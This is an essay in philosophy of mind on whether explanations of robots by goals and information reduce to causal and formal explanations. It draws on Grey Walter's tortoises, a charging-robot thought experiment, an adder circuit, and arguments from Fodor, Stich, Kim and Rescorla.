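# Can explanations by meaning be reduced to causal and formal explanation in autonomous systems?

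## Two ways of explaining what a robot does

People explain what a robot or a software agent does in two ways. They may cite its goals and the information it has, saying, for example, that a robot vacuum cleaner went into the hall because it was looking for its dock. They may also cite the currents in its circuits and the rules in its program. Philosophers have long argued about whether explanations of people and animals by goals and information reduce to explanations by causes and rules, or whether they contain something that causes and rules leave out. The same argument arises for machines, with the advantage that somebody usually has the circuit diagram and the code.

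### A robot that goes to its charger

A very early robot makes a good example because its circuit is small enough to follow. By 1949 William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, had built two battery-driven machines that he called tortoises, Elmer and Elsie. Holland (2003), in *The first biologically inspired robots*, reconstructed their workings from Walter's unpublished notes. Each tortoise had a single driven front wheel, a photocell that turned with the wheel, two vacuum tubes that amplified the photocell's signal, and two relays, which are electrically operated switches. Walter also built a hutch with a battery charger and a 20-watt lamp inside. A tortoise veered away from the lamp when its battery was fresh, but once the battery had run down it drove up to the lamp, entered the hutch and stayed there until the battery was full.

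One way to explain why the tortoise with the low battery goes to the lamp is to trace the current through its circuit. Walter (1953) explained in *The Design of M. Speculatrix* that in the dark the first tube passes its full current and holds relay 1 on. Light on the photocell makes the tube's control voltage more negative, by up to about four volts, and reduces the current. In moderate light the current falls only a little, but the second tube amplifies the change and switches relay 2 on. This stops the steering motor and gives the drive motor full power. In bright light the current falls so far that relay 1 switches off. The steering motor then starts again at half speed, and the machine swings away.

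| Light at the photocell | Relay 1 | Relay 2 | Steering motor | Drive motor | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or none | on | off | full speed | half speed | loops across the floor |
| Moderate | on | on | stopped | full speed | drives towards the light |
| Bright | off | on | half speed | full speed | veers away |
| Bright, with a low battery | on | on | stopped | full speed | drives up to the light |

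The last row matters most, but it is also the least certain. Walter said that a weak battery lowers the gain of the amplifiers, so that even a bright lamp no longer switches relay 1 off. *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015), an online history of the machines, reprints a different account from 1951 by K. H. Fletcher, in which the weak battery cannot run the steering motor, so the tortoise cannot turn away. Both men may have been explaining something that never happened. Holland found no record of the full charging cycle ever working, and the later replicas have not completed it either. It is therefore safer to treat the tortoise as a design to reason about than as a record of observed behaviour.

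A different answer to the same question leaves out the tubes and gives the rules for which movement to make in a given light and with a given charge. In current robots the rules are a program. Nav2, a widely used package of navigation software, has a component that returns "SUCCESS" when the battery is low and "FAILURE" otherwise. One line of its code compares the reported charge with a set minimum and records whether the charge is at or below it. Under a specification for a patrolling robot in the Eclipse Foundation's code repository, the robot goes to the charging station if its charge is below 30% and it is not already charging. The programmers named the result of Nav2's comparison "is_battery_low", but they could rename it "x7" throughout and the robot would move exactly as before. The program responds to a formal property, meaning one that can be identified without knowing what the symbol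 stands for.

Most onlookers would give the remaining answer, that the robot turned to the lamp because it needed to recharge and the lamp showed where the charger was. Even the engineers sometimes talked this way. Fletcher called the tortoise with the low battery "hungry" in a passage about anode currents, and a manuscript in the archive of Walter's institute describes a trip into the hutch as "simple goal-seeking".

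The answer by currents and the answer by program rules are both *causal-formal explanations*. They cite only physical causes and the formal rules by which states follow one another, without mentioning what any state of the robot is about. The answer that mentions the charger is a *semantic explanation*. It cites what the robot's states, such as its goals, beliefs or information, are about.

The *content* of a state is what it represents, and its *vehicle* is the physical or computational state that carries the content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* starts by separating the two, defining information, in the sense of semantic content, as data that are well-formed and meaningful. Being well-formed is a formal matter of obeying the rules of some code, and meaning is a further condition. The same content can have many vehicles. For example, a flashing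 red light on a dashboard and a printed sentence can both carry the information that a battery is low.

Everyday accounts mix the two kinds of explanation. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the log of a robot controlled by a language model, a program that produces text. The robot had 19% of its charge left and could not dock. The log lists a voltage of 14.11 V, a current of −0.91 A and a timeout error, along with the suggestion that the dock "may not be visible to the robot's sensors". The voltage belongs to a causal-formal explanation, while the remark about visibility concerns what the robot had information about.

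The *charging robot* combines the tortoise and the program in a single example. It has a battery meter, a light sensor and a memory cell that stores the direction of the lamp beside its charger. When the charge falls to 30% or less, the robot turns to face the stored direction and drives forward.

### Error, absence and good sense

Suppose someone puts a desk lamp at the far end of the room. The robot stores the direction of the wrong lamp, drives to it and stops there with a flat battery. In semantic terms, the robot made a mistake because it had a state that represented the charger as being where it was not. Philosophers call this misrepresentation. Yet every switch in the circuit did what it would have done on a successful trip, and every rule ran as written. One can call the trip a malfunction only by referring to what the stored direction was supposed to indicate.

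Semantic explanations can also cite things that do not exist. The lamp in Walter's original hutch set it on fire, and according to Holland, the replacement had a lamp but never got a charger. If a tortoise with a low battery drove into the new hutch to recharge, it was heading for a charger that did not exist. The missing charger could not have caused the tortoise to move, because causes have to exist in order to act. Franz Brentano, a nineteenth-century philosopher, concluded from cases like this that aboutness cannot be a physical relation, because a physical relation requires both of the things it relates to exist. A sceptic will reply that the tortoise's states were only ever about light. Who is right depends on what determines the content of those states, which rival theories of meaning try to explain.

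A semantic explanation also presents the act as a sensible thing to do, which an explanation in terms of electric currents cannot do. Turning left makes sense because the robot needs charge and has information that the charger is on the left. The same turn would be foolish if the robot's goal were to stay in the dark. An act can be sensible even when the information behind it is false, so the trip to the desk lamp was a reasonable mistake.

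Is recharging the robot's goal or its designer's? The word "autonomous" confuses this question because it has two senses. In engineering, an autonomous system is a machine that selects its actions without step-by-step human direction, as the charging robot does. In theoretical biology, it is a system that maintains itself, as a living cell does when it rebuilds its own parts. A robot that can recharge its battery but cannot replace a burnt-out motor falls well short of this second sense. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo, in *Autonomy* (2007), call the first sense behavioural autonomy and the second constitutive autonomy. They observe that talk of behavioural autonomy tends to play down the differences between artificial and living agents, while talk of constitutive autonomy treats those differences as absolute.

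In 2007, a special issue of the journal *Pragmatics & Cognition*, *Mechanicism and Autonomy*, applied the dispute over explanation to robots. Its editors, Maria Eunice Gonzalez, Willem Haselager and Itiel Dror, collected papers that disagree widely. Emmeche, in *A biosemiotic note on organisms, animals, machines, cyborgs*, held that robots are only quasi-autonomous because they presuppose the human society that makes them. Harnad, in *Maturana's Autopoietic Hermeneutics Versus Turing's Causal Methodology for Explaining Cognition*, replied to a proposal to give up Alan Turing's method of explaining a cognitive capacity by building a machine that has it. Herrera Pérez and Ziemke, in *Aristotle, autonomy and the explanation of behaviour*, suggested that designers of autonomous robots could use Aristotle's four causes, which include what a thing is for.

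### What "reducible" can mean

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, "x reduces to y" means that y is more basic and that x fully depends on it or consists in it. The usual example is the reduction of heat to the motion of molecules. The claim that one kind of explanation reduces to another can mean at least four different things, and people who accept it in one sense often reject it in another.

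The most demanding kind of reduction is *translation*. On this reading, "the robot has information that the charger is on the left" means the same as some sentence about voltages or memory cells, so anyone who understood both sentences could see that they are equivalent. Few people now expect such translations. *Identity* is less demanding. It requires only that having the information be the same thing as being in a certain physical or formal state, as water is the same thing as H₂O. Nobody could have learned that water is H₂O by studying the word "water".

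*Derivation* concerns generalisations. For example, robots that are low on charge and have information about where a charger is tend to go there, even when their internal workings are very different. To reduce this generalisation, one must derive it from the laws of circuits or the rules of programs, together with bridge laws that link goals and information to physical or formal states. *Replacement* is the claim that explainers can drop the semantic account and lose nothing. It does not follow from identity, since physicists identified heat with molecular motion and went on talking about heat. It also does not require identity, because one might stop talking about a robot's goals on the ground that it never had any.

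Much of the debate concerns supervenience, a weaker relation than reduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) sums it up with the slogan "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". Its example is a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule. The copy must match the original in colours and shapes, though not in price. Donald Davidson brought the term into the philosophy of mind in 1970 to describe how mental characteristics depend on physical ones. For robots, the claim is that two of them cannot differ in goals or information without some physical difference. In a generous form, it says that two charging robots have the same goals and information if they match atom for atom and have matching rooms and histories. Almost nobody would deny that, but none of the four reductions follows from it.

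Supervenience does not imply that two terms can be translated into each other or that the properties they describe are identical. A law of physics ties how well a metal conducts electricity to how well it conducts heat, so each property supervenes on the other. But "conducts heat" does not mean "conducts electricity", and the two properties are distinct. A robot's information might likewise be tied by a law to the number in its memory cell.

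Derivation needs bridge laws, and supervenience does not supply usable ones. It guarantees that duplicates match, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that it leaves open why they match. The need to recharge goes with a drop in amplifier gain in the tortoise and with a comparison of two numbers in the charging robot, and the list of such correlates has no obvious end. Some technical versions of supervenience do yield bridge laws, but these contain long lists of alternatives on the physical side. A review essay, *Savellos and Yalçin's Supervenience*, leans towards the view that even these laws are too weak, because they hold only as a matter of physics while reduction needs links that could not have been otherwise.

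Supervenience does not justify replacement, as an example from the Open Encyclopedia shows. The fact that 2 + 2 = 4 cannot vary at all, so it cannot vary without a change in whether a certain Sara is wearing a black T-shirt. It therefore supervenes on whether she is wearing one, but nobody would replace arithmetic with reports about her clothes.

Supervenience matters more when it fails, because everyone agrees that reduction requires it. If a semantic fact can vary while the proposed base stays the same, it does not reduce to that base. The shapes on a dollar bill depend only on where the ink is, but whether the bill is a dollar also depends on who printed it. The content of a robot's internal states may likewise depend on things outside the robot. Suppose two charging robots have identical insides, but one is in a building where a certain kind of lamp marks chargers and the other is in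 a building where it marks fire exits. Their stored directions are arguably about different things. Philosophers call such content *wide* because it depends partly on surroundings or history, so examining only the robot's insides cannot determine what the content is.

### Finding what makes a difference

Only some of the thousands of things going on in the robot when it turns explain the turn. A common way to pick them out is to consider *interventions*, changes that someone makes to one variable from outside to see what else changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes an interventionist account on which C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probability of E.

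Let B be the robot's charge in percent, and let T be 1 if it turns to the lamp and 0 if it does not. Its program makes

T = 1 if B ≤ 30, and T = 0 if B > 30.

An experimenter swaps a battery at 80% for one at 20% and leaves the lamp, the room and the program alone. The robot turns, so the battery's charge (B) is a cause of the turn (T). This inference requires that the swap affect T only through B. If the experimenter had instead drained the battery by running the robot for hours in a hot room, the heat might have disturbed the light sensor, and the turn would be weak evidence that low charge caused it.

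The robot turns whenever its charge is below 30%, so the exact charge below that level, whether 20% or 10%, makes no difference to whether it turns. The colour of its shell makes no difference either, so a good explanation leaves it out. The philosopher Michael Strevens reaches a similar result by starting with every physical influence on an event and removing those that weren't needed for it to happen. A good explanation also lets us work out what would have happened under different conditions. For example, the robot would have turned sooner if the threshold had been 50%. The rule fails when the charge is close to zero, because the motors have no power and the robot does not turn, whatever its program contains.

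So far B is a plain physical quantity. Suppose the experimenter overwrites the memory cell, changing the stored direction from left to right. The robot turns right. This doesn't show whether the information made the difference or only the number that carries it, because overwriting the cell changed both. Now suppose the experimenter leaves the cell alone but moves the lamp and the charger across the room after the robot has stored their direction. The stored direction is now false, but the robot turns exactly as it would if the direction were true. Results like this are the starting point for the claim that content causes nothing and only its vehicle has effects.

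## The argument that only form and physics do causal work

The view that only vehicles have effects owes much of its appeal to computers. In a 1980 essay reprinted in Haugeland's collection *Mind Design*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that human thinking is a kind of computation and that meaning plays no direct part in how a computation runs. For Fodor, a computation is symbolic because it operates on representations, and formal because what it does to them depends only on something like their shape. Under this second requirement, the *formality condition*, mental processes have access to the formal properties of representations but not to their truth, reference or meaning.

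Fodor conceded that he could not say in general what "formal" means, because nobody has a complete list of the semantic properties it is supposed to exclude. He left "shape" as a metaphor. In a later passage, which Figdor's *Semantic Externalism and the Mechanics of Thought* (2008) quotes, he compared a symbol to a key, whose geometry determines which locks it will open.

### An adder and its readings

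A circuit that adds two binary digits makes the metaphor more concrete. It has two input wires, A and B, and two output wires, C and S. Each wire is either low (0 to 1 volt) or high (4 to 5 volts). The transistors make C high when both inputs are high, and S high when exactly one input is high.

| A | B | C | S | Reading low as 0, high as 1 | Reading low as 1, high as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
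| low | low | low | low | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 3 |
| low | high | low | high | 0 and 1 give 1 | 1 and 0 give 2 |
| high | low | low | high | 1 and 0 give 1 | 0 and 1 give 2 |
| high | high | high | low | 1 and 1 give 2 | 0 and 0 give 1 |

The first four columns give the rule by which the circuit works, without using numbers. In the fifth column, a low wire represents the digit 0 and a high wire represents 1. C and S together form a two-digit binary number, with C as the twos digit and S as the ones digit. On this reading, 2C + S = A + B in every row, so the circuit adds.

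Now read low as 1 and high as 0. The new input digits are a = 1 − A and b = 1 − B, and the new output number is

2(1 − C) + (1 − S) = 3 − (A + B) = a + b + 1.

The adder now gives the sum plus one, although its wiring hasn't changed. Someone could also connect A and B to switches on two doors, ignore numbers, and treat a high voltage on S as a sign that exactly one door is open. The transistors would do the same thing under each of these interpretations.

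Fodor saw this as good news about the mind. Logicians, especially Gottlob Frege, had written rules of inference that refer only to the shapes of sentences and still lead from truths to truths. For example, given "P" and "if P then Q", one can write "Q" without knowing what either letter stands for. Computer science then showed how to build machines that follow such rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, Fodor combined the two discoveries to explain how a physical thing can be rational. It follows the shapes of sentences, which match their meanings well enough to preserve truth.

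The match can fail completely without affecting the machine. Fodor's example was a program by Terry Winograd that arranged imaginary blocks, reported where they were and discussed its plans in something like English. Winograd had set the computer's memory to what it would have contained if the blocks had been real, so all the program's "beliefs" were false, but it ran no differently. Fodor also imagined a machine that answers a typed question about baseball by printing that the pitcher Robin Roberts won 28 games. The programmer may take the printout as a statement about Roberts, but that interpretation does not affect the computation.

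### From form to the irrelevance of content

Fodor did not want to give up beliefs and desires. He held that thoughts with different contents must involve formally different representations, so a difference in content would come with a difference in shape, which could then affect behaviour. But if shape has all the effects, it is hard to see what is left for content. Harbecke and Shagrir (2026), in *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, call this inference the *sensitivity argument*, and resist it on the ground that one physical state can realise several formalisms. Figdor extracts a version of it from a paradox that the philosopher Ned Block published in 1990. In slightly different words, it runs:

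1. The processes inside a computing system respond only to the formal properties of its states and not to their content.
2. A property of a state affects what the system does only if the processes inside respond to that property.
3. Therefore the content of a state does not affect what the system does. Content is causally irrelevant.

The charging robot's program passes the number in the memory cell to the steering motor. If the cell holds 40, the robot turns 40 degrees to the left. It would turn just as far if 40 stood for a price or for nothing.

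The argument is valid, but it depends on what "respond to" means. Philosophers say that computation is "sensitive" to syntax, has "access" only to syntax or operates "in virtue of" syntax, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that it is unclear whether these phrases are equivalent. "Respond to" might mean that no component of the robot detects content as something additional to the number in the cell. Premise 1 is then surely true, but premise 2 becomes doubtful. No component of a gas detects its temperature as something additional to the motion of the molecules, yet heating a gas in a sealed tank raises the pressure. Alternatively, the claim might be that no change in content would change what the robot does. Premise 2 then looks safe, but premise 1 already asserts what the argument was supposed to prove.

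Fodor answered that formal processes *implement* laws about content. Tall parents tend to have tall children, and genes implement this regularity, though the genetic explanation doesn't refer to anyone's height. Similarly, people who want water and believe there is some at the sink tend to go to the sink, and formal operations in their heads make this happen. In reply, the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the positions of a moving car's shadow follow a stable pattern, though no position causes the next. Implementation guarantees that there are regularities involving content, but showing that content is a cause in them takes further argument.

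### Two robots with the same insides

The adder's meaning comes from whoever reads it, so, as expected, that meaning has no effect on the transistors. The charging robot seems different because the number in its memory cell came from a real lamp. A second argument applies to content that depends on a system's surroundings.

The two charging robots described earlier have identical insides, but blue lamps mark chargers in one robot's building and fire exits in the other's. In the second building, staff collect robots with run-down batteries from the exits. Each robot is at 25% charge and has stored the direction of a blue lamp 40 degrees to its left. If content depends on what the lamps mark, one robot has information about where a charger is and the other about where an exit is. Yet both turn 40 degrees to the left and drive forward. If someone had swapped the robots the night before, the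 movement in each building would have been the same.

The model for such cases is Hilary Putnam's 1975 thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that its rivers and taps contain a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Putnam argued that the word "water" refers to different things on the two planets, and Tyler Burge extended the point to thoughts. A person on Earth and a duplicate on Twin Earth both walk to the tap, though one wants water and the other wants XYZ. In the 1980s Fodor argued that surroundings can influence behaviour only by changing something in the brain, because there is no psychological action at a distance. In Figdor's summary, the contents of ordinary mental states do not supervene on a thinker's intrinsic physical properties, meaning those it could have whatever its environment was like. Only intrinsic physical properties, or properties that supervene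 on them, can have effects, so content has no effects.

One response is to appeal only to *narrow* content, which internal duplicates always share. The twin robots might both have information about the direction of the blue lamp, while the difference between chargers and exits would be a matter for the people who run the buildings. This response avoids the argument from wide content but not the sensitivity argument, which doesn't depend on the surroundings.

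Figdor instead rejects the second premise. She argues that neuroscience gives no good reason to think that all brain structures are intrinsic, because a structure's identity may depend on the environment. If some contents supervene on structures that depend on the environment in this way, they could have effects for the same reason that syntax does. She claims only that a computational theory of mind is compatible with content being a cause. This does not help much with the twin robots, because an engineer can specify every part of their steering without mentioning the building.

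Fodor later accepted wide content and tried to show that twins do not undermine computational psychology. In *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, Brook and Stainton (1997) take him to hold that psychology needs content and computation to go together reliably but can tolerate exceptions. For example, things that look like dollar bills usually are dollar bills because the police suppress counterfeiting. Fodor promised similar mechanisms for content, but Brook and Stainton object that he provided none for Twin Earth cases and merely said that such cases do not happen in our world. He may be right about water, but his reply is much weaker for robots, since a manufacturer that ships thousands of identical machines to buildings with different signs will routinely produce twins.

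### Doing without content

Stephen Stich concluded in 1983 that psychology should therefore describe the mind in formal terms and stop mentioning content. He granted that mental states have content, but asked what a science gains by citing it once the formal description is complete. His argument rests on a principle of psychological autonomy, under which psychological explanations may cite only properties that supervene on an agent's current internal physical state. By this standard the twin robots are psychological duplicates, and a good theory should treat them alike.

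In *Cognitive Computation sans Representation*, Schweizer illustrates the proposal with the example of Jones, who believes that lager quenches thirst. On Fodor's theory, her brain contains a sentence in an internal code that means "lager quenches thirst". Stich keeps the sentence but removes its meaning, and the string of symbols still interacts with other strings that function as desires, and Jones still gets up and reaches for a pint.

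Burge attacked the autonomy principle by pointing to other sciences. Physiologists classify an organ as a heart because its function in the body is to pump blood, which is a fact about the organ's relations to other things. It is not obvious why psychology may not classify by relations too. Burge's argument shows that a respectable science can use wide categories, but it does not show that features outside the organ affect what happens inside it.

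Schweizer goes further than Stich, who kept the everyday division of the mind into beliefs and desires. Schweizer's main premise is that a machine or a person can, by definition, carry out an effective procedure without knowing what the symbols mean. For example, if a machine computes "or" with 0 for false and 1 for true, swapping the two meanings makes it compute "and" without changing its operation. If thinking is executing such procedures, any meaning the symbols have is superfluous to it.

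He accepts that animals and machines contain internal maps and other structures that match their surroundings. He regards the match as calibration, like that of a well-adjusted instrument, and "represent" as convenient shorthand for it. He also poses a dilemma for anyone who thinks wide content has effects. Strong sunlight can disturb a laptop's computations, but only by overheating parts inside it. If a wide factor influences a computation without changing anything inside the machine, it must act by some mysterious force. If the theorist avoids this by counting the factor as part of the procedure, the result is a new, larger procedure.

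The dilemma is effective against the claim that the fire exit directly controls the robot. It is less effective against the claim that content matters *by way of* internal changes, which needs no mysterious force. Schweizer would answer that the procedure is already sufficient to account for everything the system does. But this rules out content only if a sufficient cause at one level excludes a cause at another.

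### Competition between explanations

Norman Malcolm thought that a complete neurophysiological explanation of behavior would leave no room for a purposive one. His example, set out for students in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Malcolm's Argument*, is a man who climbs a ladder because the wind has blown his hat onto a roof. On the purposive explanation, anyone who wants his hat back and believes he has to climb a ladder to get it will climb, if nothing interferes. On the neurophysiological explanation, an organism with a certain structure makes a certain movement whenever it is in a certain neural state. Malcolm asked whether the neural law could be the more basic of the two and so explain why the purposive principle holds.

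Malcolm illustrated what he meant by "more basic" with hunger. People who go without food for long enough become hungry, but only because their cells starve. If their cells starved for some other reason, they would still be hungry. The regularity about fasting therefore depends on the regularity about cells. Malcolm argued that purposive principles cannot depend on neural laws in this way. Wanting something means, in part, that a person will do what he thinks necessary to get it, so the principle could not fail. Neural laws could have been different, so he concluded that the principle does not depend on them.

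Malcolm concluded that the two explanations compete. If a theory of the nervous system explains every movement the man makes, he would have climbed the ladder whatever he intended, and his intentions were never a cause. The course page extends this to machines. Every movement of a machine has a mechanical explanation, so no movement has a purposive one, and no machine acts autonomously.

The argument is weak where it moves from the principle to its application. Even if it is necessarily true that anyone who wants his hat and believes he must climb to get it will climb if nothing interferes, it is a contingent fact that this man wants his hat, and that fact may depend entirely on his nervous system. Similarly, an accurate clock by definition shows twelve at noon, but whether the clock in the hall is accurate depends on its gears, and calling it accurate is compatible with describing the gears.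 The robot's circuit could likewise be what makes it true that the robot has the goal of recharging.

Jaegwon Kim's *exclusion argument* makes mental and physical causes compete without any claim about what could not fail. Gebharter (2024) summarises it in *Mental causation interventionism probabilistic supervenience*. If mental properties supervene on physical ones but are not identical with them, every physical state has a sufficient physical cause, and events do not systematically have two separate sufficient causes, then mental properties have no effects. In the robot's case, the electrical state of its circuits is enough to make it turn. If its having information about the charger is distinct from that state, then either the information does nothing or the turn has two sufficient causes, like the death of a prisoner struck by two bullets at once, each fatal. This might happen occasionally,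 but it would be an extraordinary coincidence if it happened every time the robot turned.

A reductionist can avoid this conclusion by denying the first assumption. If having the information is the same thing as being in the electrical state, then the information has all the effects of that state. Kim's argument can therefore be used to argue for reduction in the sense of identity. The twin robots make this reply harder to defend, because they share their electrical state but differ in wide content. Their wide content could be identical only with some larger physical arrangement that includes the building and its lamps, and that arrangement does not drive the motor.

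The argument may also prove too much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* discusses the worry that it would rule out causes in biology, geology and economics as well. It also applies to formal properties. A wire in the adder is high at any voltage from 4 to 5 volts. If the wire is at 4.3 volts, that exact voltage is enough to switch the next transistor, and being high is a distinct property that supervenes on it. By Kim's reasoning, being high has no effects, and neither does any rule that mentions it. The exclusion argument therefore cannot show that form does causal work while content does not, because it rules out both as causes.

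### What would change if the content changed

Interventionists deny that a sufficient cause at one level rules out causes at other levels. At every level, they count a factor as a cause if intervening on it would change the effect. This is the test that showed the robot's charge to be a cause of its turn. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025) extends the test to computers by treating computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation.

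A factor passes the test if *some* change in it would change the effect, even if other changes would not. The test also does not require identifying a mechanism. In *Bayesian Models*, an interview with 3:16, the philosopher Michael Rescorla gives the example of a gas in a container. The gas's temperature explains its pressure because changing the temperature is a way of changing the pressure, and one can know this without tracking individual molecules. The length of a flagpole's shadow does not explain the pole's height, even though one can calculate the height from it, because moving the light to lengthen the shadow does not make the pole taller.

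Rescorla (2018), in *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation*, argues that psychology explains in this way. One of his examples is motion perception. Some models assume that the visual system assigns a high initial probability to the hypothesis that objects move slowly, and this single assumption accounts for several illusions. If an experimenter changes that probability, people's estimates of speed change with it. The models describe how the estimates depend on the probability without describing the neurons responsible.

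In *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation*, Rescorla (2012) applies the same test to the sensitivity argument. As he explained to 3:16, the answer depends on where a system's content comes from. The states of an ordinary computer mean something only because people interpret them. We can therefore intervene on their content just by reinterpreting them, as in the adder example, and this doesn't change any later step of the computation. Rescorla agrees with Fodor and Schweizer that content is irrelevant for ordinary computers.

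He argues that people are different because the content of their mental states arises partly from how those states work together and from people's causal dealings with the world. Announcing a new interpretation cannot turn a person's desire for water into a desire for orange juice. That change would require replacing a representation of water with one of orange juice, and the person would then behave differently, perhaps by going to the refrigerator instead of the sink. At least some interventions on content therefore change behaviour, which is all that causal relevance requires. On this view, premise 1 of the sensitivity argument is false of people.

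Rescorla also rejects the view that computation is formal manipulation, which made premise 1 look obvious. Textbooks define a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, as a device that writes, erases and moves between symbols according to a table of rules. The definition does not specify what makes two marks the same symbol. Most philosophers assume that it must be something like shape, but it could also be partly what the marks represent, such as water, and the rules could be written for symbols identified in this way. Rescorla calls such representations "semantically permeated". He adds that the sciences of perception, motor control and navigation describe estimates of sizes and positions, and he finds nothing in them like the meaningless internal sentences that Fodor proposed.

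According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of form reply that we also want to reveal the mechanism with a local description, one that ignores a symbol's history and its relations to the world. An engineer with a faulty charging robot needs such a description. But Rescorla's point about definitions still holds. The mathematics of computation does not by itself establish that symbols are meaningless shapes.

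### Holding the vehicle fixed

The most serious objection to the interventionist reply is that overwriting the robot's memory cell changes the number and the content together. A critic will say that a fair test must change the content while holding its vehicle fixed, just as a fair test of a drug holds the patient's diet fixed. If such a test is impossible, nobody can show that content makes a difference, and if it is possible, the robot will move exactly as before.

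In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, Woodward (2011) addresses what to hold fixed and defends the idea that a property can have effects even though it supervenes on a different property. The gas shows why the critic's demand can be unreasonable. Nobody can raise its temperature while every molecule keeps its speed, but it does not follow that temperature has no effect on pressure. Holding other factors fixed makes sense only when they can vary independently, as diet and drug can, and a property cannot vary independently of whatever determines it.

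Content is only partly like temperature. The motions of a gas's molecules determine its temperature, but the number in the robot's cell does not by itself determine what it is about. So some of the tests the critic demands are possible after all.

| Change from outside | Vehicle | Content | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reader swaps the meanings of high and low in the adder | same | different | same |
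| The robot's twin takes its place, in a building where the lamps mark exits | same | different | same |
| An experimenter overwrites "left" with "right" in the robot's cell | different | different | different |
| A wire in the adder goes from 4.2 to 4.6 volts | slightly different | same | same |

The second row is consistent with Rescorla's view. It describes one change of content that makes no difference to the movement, but a cause needs only some changes that do, and the third row describes one. A sceptic can reply that the new number in the cell might produce the new movement and, separately, the new content, as a drop in air pressure produces both a falling barometer and a storm. Overwriting the cell would then not be an intervention on content, just as lowering the air pressure is not an intervention on the barometer.

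Which comparison fits depends on which difference in content is meant. If a robot's code and steering stay the same, its stored direction cannot change from left to right unless the number changes. The number is related to the direction roughly as the molecules are to the temperature, so this part of the content plausibly makes a difference to the turn. But the same number can store the direction of a charger or of an exit, and which of the two it is makes no difference to the turn. The twin robots therefore show that one component of wide content has no effect on one kind of movement, not that content as such has no effects.

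### Causes of the right size

Some interventionists go further and argue that the detailed physical cause is often the worse candidate. When the robot turns to the lamp at a charge of 22%, the exact figure makes no difference. The fact that the charge is at or below 30% matches the effect better, since without it the robot would not have turned. Philosophers call such a cause *proportional*, meaning that it contains enough to bring about the effect and only details on which the effect depends.

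Christian List and Peter Menzies used a condition of this kind to reverse the exclusion argument. In their account, something causes an effect only if the effect occurs when it is present and would not occur if it were absent. A voltage of exactly 4.3 volts on a wire of the adder fails the second requirement, because 4.4 volts would have had the same result. The wire's being high meets both requirements, so this higher-level property is the cause and the exact voltage is not, even though that voltage was sufficient for the result.

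Other interventionists think this gives proportionality too much weight. Woodward (2014), in *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument*, defends an interventionist answer to Kim that differs from Menzies and List's, partly on this point. Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, agrees that interventionism is the right way to answer Kim but thinks it is a mistake to focus on multiple realisation (the fact that many physical states can realise the same higher-level state). It does seem odd to say that a voltage of 4.3 volts played no causal part in switching the next transistor. A more cautious claim is that the exact voltage and the higher-level state are both causes, and that proportionality determines which one to cite in an explanation.

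The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* makes a similar argument about brains. It says that neurons respond to patterns whose low-level details can vary without changing the response, and concludes that neural vehicles do not do all the real causal work. This counts against anyone who thinks that only the finest physical details are causes, but less against Fodor or Stich, because a pattern that stays the same while its details vary is what they mean by a formal property.

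Proportionality can favour content over form only if the form also varies in some cases. A fleet of robots, for example, might store the direction of the charger in different ways. One uses a number of degrees, another a letter for a compass point, and an old model the charge on a capacitor. All of them turn left when they are low on power and have information that the charger is on the left. They share no symbol or voltage, so the information is the best-proportioned cause that applies to the whole fleet. Within the single robot that uses degrees, the number is an equally well-proportioned cause. For the twins, what the lamp marks is surplus detail, just as the exact charge was.

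This all assumes that the robots have content of their own. Rescorla denied that ordinary computers do, but said that a really sophisticated robot might be different and set that case aside. The charging robot is simple, but its memory cell gets its number from a lamp through a sensor. Suppose a visitor declares that the number stands for the way to the kitchen. Either the content changes, and is then as causally idle as the interpretations of the adder, or the visitor is wrong. To decide which, we need a relation that makes a state about one thing and not another, and a reductionist needs to describe that relation without using the notion of meaning. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan lists the main candidates as causal relations that carry information and functions that evolution has fixed, though she herself treats content as a gloss on the computation. Fred Dretske combined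 information with functions that a system acquires through its own learning, and argued that a state's meaning can then help to explain why the state came to control a movement.

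## Accounting for meaning by information, history and function

The oldest modern candidate for such a relation was an account of goals. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) argued that purpose is a proper subject for science and that some machines have it. The paper called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning an end state in which whatever is behaving stands in a definite relation, spatial or temporal, to some other thing or happening. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition. A clock is made for a purpose, but its behaviour is not purposeful in this sense because its movement does not tend towards any particular final state.

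Rosenblueth and colleagues had in mind negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls what the machine does next. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, restated this as the effects of the machine's behaviour acting back on the machine and opposing whatever it is doing. Suppose a lamp lies e degrees to the left of a robot's heading, and the robot turns left at a rate of k × e, with k positive. The turn shrinks e, the smaller e slows the turn, and once e reaches zero the robot drives straight at the lamp. If k is too large for the speed of the sensor and motor, the robot overshoots, corrects too hard and swings ever more widely. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouth.

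This account does not refer to meaning or require a future event to cause a present one. The error that steers the robot exists before any docking occurs.

The account has trouble with cases where the goal is missing. Rosenblueth and colleagues held that "some signals from the goal are necessary at some time" to direct behaviour. Walter's replacement hutch had a lamp but no charger, so all the signals came from the lamp. On this account, a tortoise heading there either had no goal or had the lamp as its goal. The charging robot's trip to the desk lamp raises a similar problem. Only the lamp sent it signals, and the robot reached the lamp, so on this account the trip succeeded even though the robot ended up with a flat battery.

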